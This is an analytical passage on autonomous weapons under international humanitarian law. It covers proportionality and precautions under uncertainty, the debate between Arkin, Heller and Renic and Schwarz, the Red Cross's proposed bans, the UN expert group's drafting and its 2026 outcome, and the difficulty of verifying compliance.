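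*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are predictions. Suppose an officer sends a munition to destroy one missile launcher, which she thinks is equally likely to be in a quarry, beside a road or in a clinic's yard. She expects an attack to kill no civilians at the quarry, two at the road and 40 at the clinic, an average of 14. If she thinks the launcher is important enough to justify 15 deaths but not 40, the average seems acceptable, but there is a one in three chance that the munition will make an attack she would have had to refuse.

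The law sets no ratio between launchers and lives, so the numbers only illustrate the structure of the problem. A pilot who found the launcher at the clinic could make the judgment then, but the officer has to make it for all three places at once, and she can exclude the clinic from the search area only if she knows it is there. Perfect recognition software would not help, because it would correctly identify the launcher in the yard as a launcher.

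The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. If nobody can recall a munition, its user can cancel the attack only before launch, unless the designers have built in a rule for breaking it off. The user then has to predict changes that a pilot could have seen.

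None of these rules requires certainty. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during a retreat. He had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him, and the tribunal judged him on the information he had at the time. An officer whose well-tested munition fails in a way nobody could have expected has a similar defence. That defence is much weaker if the munition was untested, because the officer knew when she launched it that she did not know what it would do.

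Switzerland made the same point at the September talks, asking how a state could comply with the law, or estimate collateral damage, if it could not anticipate a weapon's effects.

### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually comply with these rules better than people do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block an attack unless it satisfied constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A robot does not fear for its life, so it could hold fire until it was sure. It would not act out of revenge, and it could report violations by the soldiers around it.

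Arkin had evidence that soldiers' conduct is a low standard for robots to meet. In an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and around one in ten reported mistreating one. Arkin argues that robots should behave better than soldiers do, though not necessarily perfectly, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

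The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an ideal person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on good judgment. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat, where exhaustion, fear, anger and bias distort what people see and do. Compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare someone, but other emotions lead them to kill people they should have spared.

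The air defence cases support both sides. Software that compared altitudes would have shown the crew of the USS Vincennes that the airliner was climbing, but the Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Arkin and Heller are right that critics should compare weapons with real soldiers, but no published trial shows that an autonomous weapon follows the law better than soldiers when civilians are present.

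In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz object to the ideal of unemotional killing itself. They point out that some of the worst atrocities in history were systematic, carried out by people following procedures. Such killing sorts people into categories and treats them as objects to process, which devalues the victims and weakens the killers' sense that they are making a moral choice. They argue that autonomous weapons reproduce and sometimes intensify these conditions, and that removing hatred and panic from killing therefore does not make it humane.

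A defender could reply that those atrocities were wrong mainly because of whom the killers chose, and that a weapon which reliably attacked only lawful targets would be nothing like them. This reply is fair for a single attack but weaker for a whole campaign, because an army that can kill more easily may kill more. If soldiers make 100 attacks and 10 percent hit the wrong people, there are 10 wrongful attacks. If machines halve the error rate but the army uses them for 500 attacks, the number rises to 25. Whether armies would attack more often is an empirical question, and the allegation that Israeli software marked 37,000 people as suspected militants is one reason to take the possibility seriously.

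Machines would also carry out unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers. Arkin's ethical governor could block an attack on a village, but only if someone had entered the constraints that forbid it. A government planning a massacre could leave those constraints out, and might find that easier than recruiting enough willing soldiers.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict the rest. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC explains the ban on unpredictable weapons by contrasting them with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. The contrast is a little too simple, because somebody who fires into fog can predict the bullet's path but not whom it will hit.

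The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a proposed ban on using weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ban appears in a draft by the UN weapons convention's expert group. Because it concerns effects, it applies whether the uncertainty comes from the software, the surroundings or the user not knowing where the target will be.

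The draft did not include a ban on targeting people. The Red Cross proposed one that would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or with a target profile that represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It worries about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

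Under this rule, an automatic border gun that fires at anyone who fails to give a password would be illegal, however well it recognised people. A munition that attacks tanks would still be legal, even though there are people inside, because its target profile describes the tank. This distinction can be defended, even though both weapons kill people, because a tank is a military object whoever is in it, while a person may stop being a lawful target by raising his hands.

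The Red Cross would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, warships, tanks and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is back in ordinary use by the time of the attack. A munition with a target profile for buses could not detect the change.

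This restriction could matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's, where software may already be selecting trucks as targets on supply roads. Under it, an autonomous drone could search for military trucks but not for the civilian pickups that armies also use. The enemy would have a reason to move its supplies in civilian vehicles. A person could still look at one of these vehicles and choose to attack it, but the defender would need more operators to do this.

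### How the American directive compares

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any of these categories. An American commander could use an autonomous weapon against people if it passed the legal and technical reviews and the relevant officials approved it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in some cases of urgent military need.

The two approaches are closer on predictability than the diplomatic dispute over them suggests. The directive requires tests to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated", and it requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include being "traceable" and "reliable". Yet at the September talks the American delegation wanted to delete a paragraph asking for weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. The United States can consistently hold both positions if it objects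 to other states turning its own standards into law. A president can change a directive without other states' consent, and the review that the White House ordered in 2026 may change this one.

### What the expert group agreed

The UN expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 writing "elements of an instrument", working from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does. The wording on predictability was unsettled. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that some participants at consultations before the 2026 sessions complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright.

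By July 2026 the draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September the chair circulated a revision without "explainable". He also removed a paragraph about manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring prohibited weapons. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Germany, Chile and several others regretted the paragraph's removal, since a rule that covers only use lets a state build and store weapons it may never lawfully use.

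Another argument concerned the words "as feasible", which the revision attached to the factors people should consider in exercising judgment. Armies most want autonomous weapons in intense fighting, and Sri Lanka warned that an army could use these words to justify unsupervised attacks there by saying that supervision was not feasible.

Russia wanted the draft to say that certain weapons "must not be used" rather than that their use "is prohibited", and called the change a matter of style. Norway thought the meaning was more or less the same but preferred a clear prohibition. The next day Türkiye described the paragraphs as phrased with "must", so Russia's wording was probably adopted.

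The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. Earlier that day, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained how he interpreted its definition. In his reading, a weapon falls under the definition because of what it *can* do, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the planners have identified. It includes a weapon that receives only a category and must determine which objects belong to it. This is clearer than the American definition, which depends partly on the user's intention, but it does not settle the case of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

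The consensus on the report was weak. Türkiye joined it on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control, and added that the group's work should not become the basis of a treaty. Austria wanted a treaty based on that work. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes but called the report a solid basis for negotiations.

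### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block the negotiations.

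Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia also opposed letting observers participate, according to UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so after talks that lasted into the early hours of 21 November, members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

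The expert group now has two years to write the instrument. According to Anews, it can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to binding rules was still open, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the members have agreed for the first time to produce a text, but a state that wants no treaty can still block one in 2028.

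Russia had said at the preparatory meeting that it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, sees no convincing argument for further restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It agrees that people should control them but wants each state to decide how. Its claim about reducing harm is essentially Arkin's argument, without his condition that the weapons first be proven.

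The American objections were more technical. The delegation said it was willing to work with most of the ideas in the draft, provided that each measure served compliance with humanitarian law. It was unhappy with terms such as "predictable" and worried about the word "must" because states have different obligations. Israel supported deleting the paragraph on predictability, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law. Military advantage is presumably also a motive, since Russia, the United States and Israel all develop such weapons, and CNA describes the first two as wanting more freedom to act.

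The states that want a treaty do not think existing law is enough. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted room for measures that go beyond humanitarian law if they are useful for other purposes. This disagreement probably matters more than any single word in the draft, because if the new instrument may only restate existing law, the Red Cross cannot get the ban it wants on using autonomous weapons to target people.

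Supporters of a treaty include countries with large arms industries. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 members, including France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Pakistan. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 members of the convention. LB.ua reports that Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. China welcomed the experts' report and said it supported developing rules by consensus.

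Governments that lose patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could negotiate elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly can act by majority vote. States have gone outside the convention before, to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several European countries bordering Russia have recently left the mine treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than one that Russia and the United States would accept, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

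### Whether "unpredictable" can be a legal category

Türkiye told the experts that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for software that learns, or for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan, which wanted to keep the reference to predictability, agreed and said nobody was asking for absolute predictability. The practical question is therefore how much predictability is enough.

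An error rate by itself is not enough to define which weapons are unpredictable. Suppose that a treaty called a weapon unpredictable if it attacked the wrong object more than once in 1,000 attacks. A munition that did so once in 10,000 attacks over desert and once in 50 over towns would be both lawful and unlawful. A rule about how the weapon is used avoids this contradiction, because it could let a state use the munition over desert but not over towns. The draft's ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit works this way.

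At the talks, a representative of Nottingham University proposed defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". Engineers could test whether a weapon meets this definition, but one that does could still do something terrible in conditions nobody had foreseen, which is the main reason to worry about unpredictable weapons. A treaty could partly fix this by forbidding states to use a weapon outside the conditions in which they have tested it. Before using the weapon in a town, an officer would then need evidence that the town resembled the test sites, rather than just having no reason to expect trouble.

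The law of war often uses vague words. Soldiers and lawyers have been able to work with "excessive" harm for almost half a century without turning it into a number, partly because they have many past attacks to argue about. There are few public cases involving autonomous weapons, and scenarios can only partly substitute for real cases. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the talks, lists four workshops at which delegates could work through realistic uses of these weapons and the legal questions they raise. If lawyers from hostile countries often reached the same answers, that would be good evidence that the category is usable.

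Another weakness of the draft's wording is that it prohibits effects that users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by" humanitarian law, which already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The American delegation noted that the paragraph overlapped with others. The Red Cross sees the paragraph as putting the existing ban into practice, which would be useful if it made armies document their predictions before an attack. On its own, though, the paragraph may give a government that considers its weapons lawful no reason to change anything.

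A treaty can prohibit particular features that make a weapon's behavior very hard to predict. It could ban software that can change, after launch, how it selects targets, or limit how long and how far a weapon may search. Such rules would miss some dangerous weapons and restrict some harmless ones, but an officer would know before launching a weapon whether doing so would break them.

### Checking whether states comply

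Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be a line of software. A state could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other in a war. Inspecting the code would reveal more, but Türkiye said that the report should not require states to share source code or training data, and most armies would probably agree. Even a cooperative state would worry about helping an enemy fool its weapons.

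Pakistan considered traceability a partial solution and argued that there could be no accountability without it. If a weapon records what its sensors detected, which version of its software was running and who authorised the attack, investigators can compare the result with what its users predicted. This would help to answer Sparrow's objection, because investigators could use the record to trace the error to the tester, the manufacturer or the officer.

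Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) proposed a way to make such records trustworthy without publishing them. The state would keep the full record of each attack and give an international body only a short code calculated from it. Changing the record would change the code, so if investigators later demanded the record, they could tell whether somebody had altered it. This would not reveal an attack that the state never registered, or show whether an operator who approved a target had thought about it.

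Inspectors can check limits on hardware without seeing any code, by examining a munition's battery or fuel tank to estimate how long it can fly and by measuring its warhead. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be harder to verify because an army could load a new target profile overnight, but investigators could look for evidence in advertisements, training manuals and captured weapons. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would be the hardest to verify from outside, because a state could break it with a weapon it is allowed to own by using that weapon somewhere it has never tested it.
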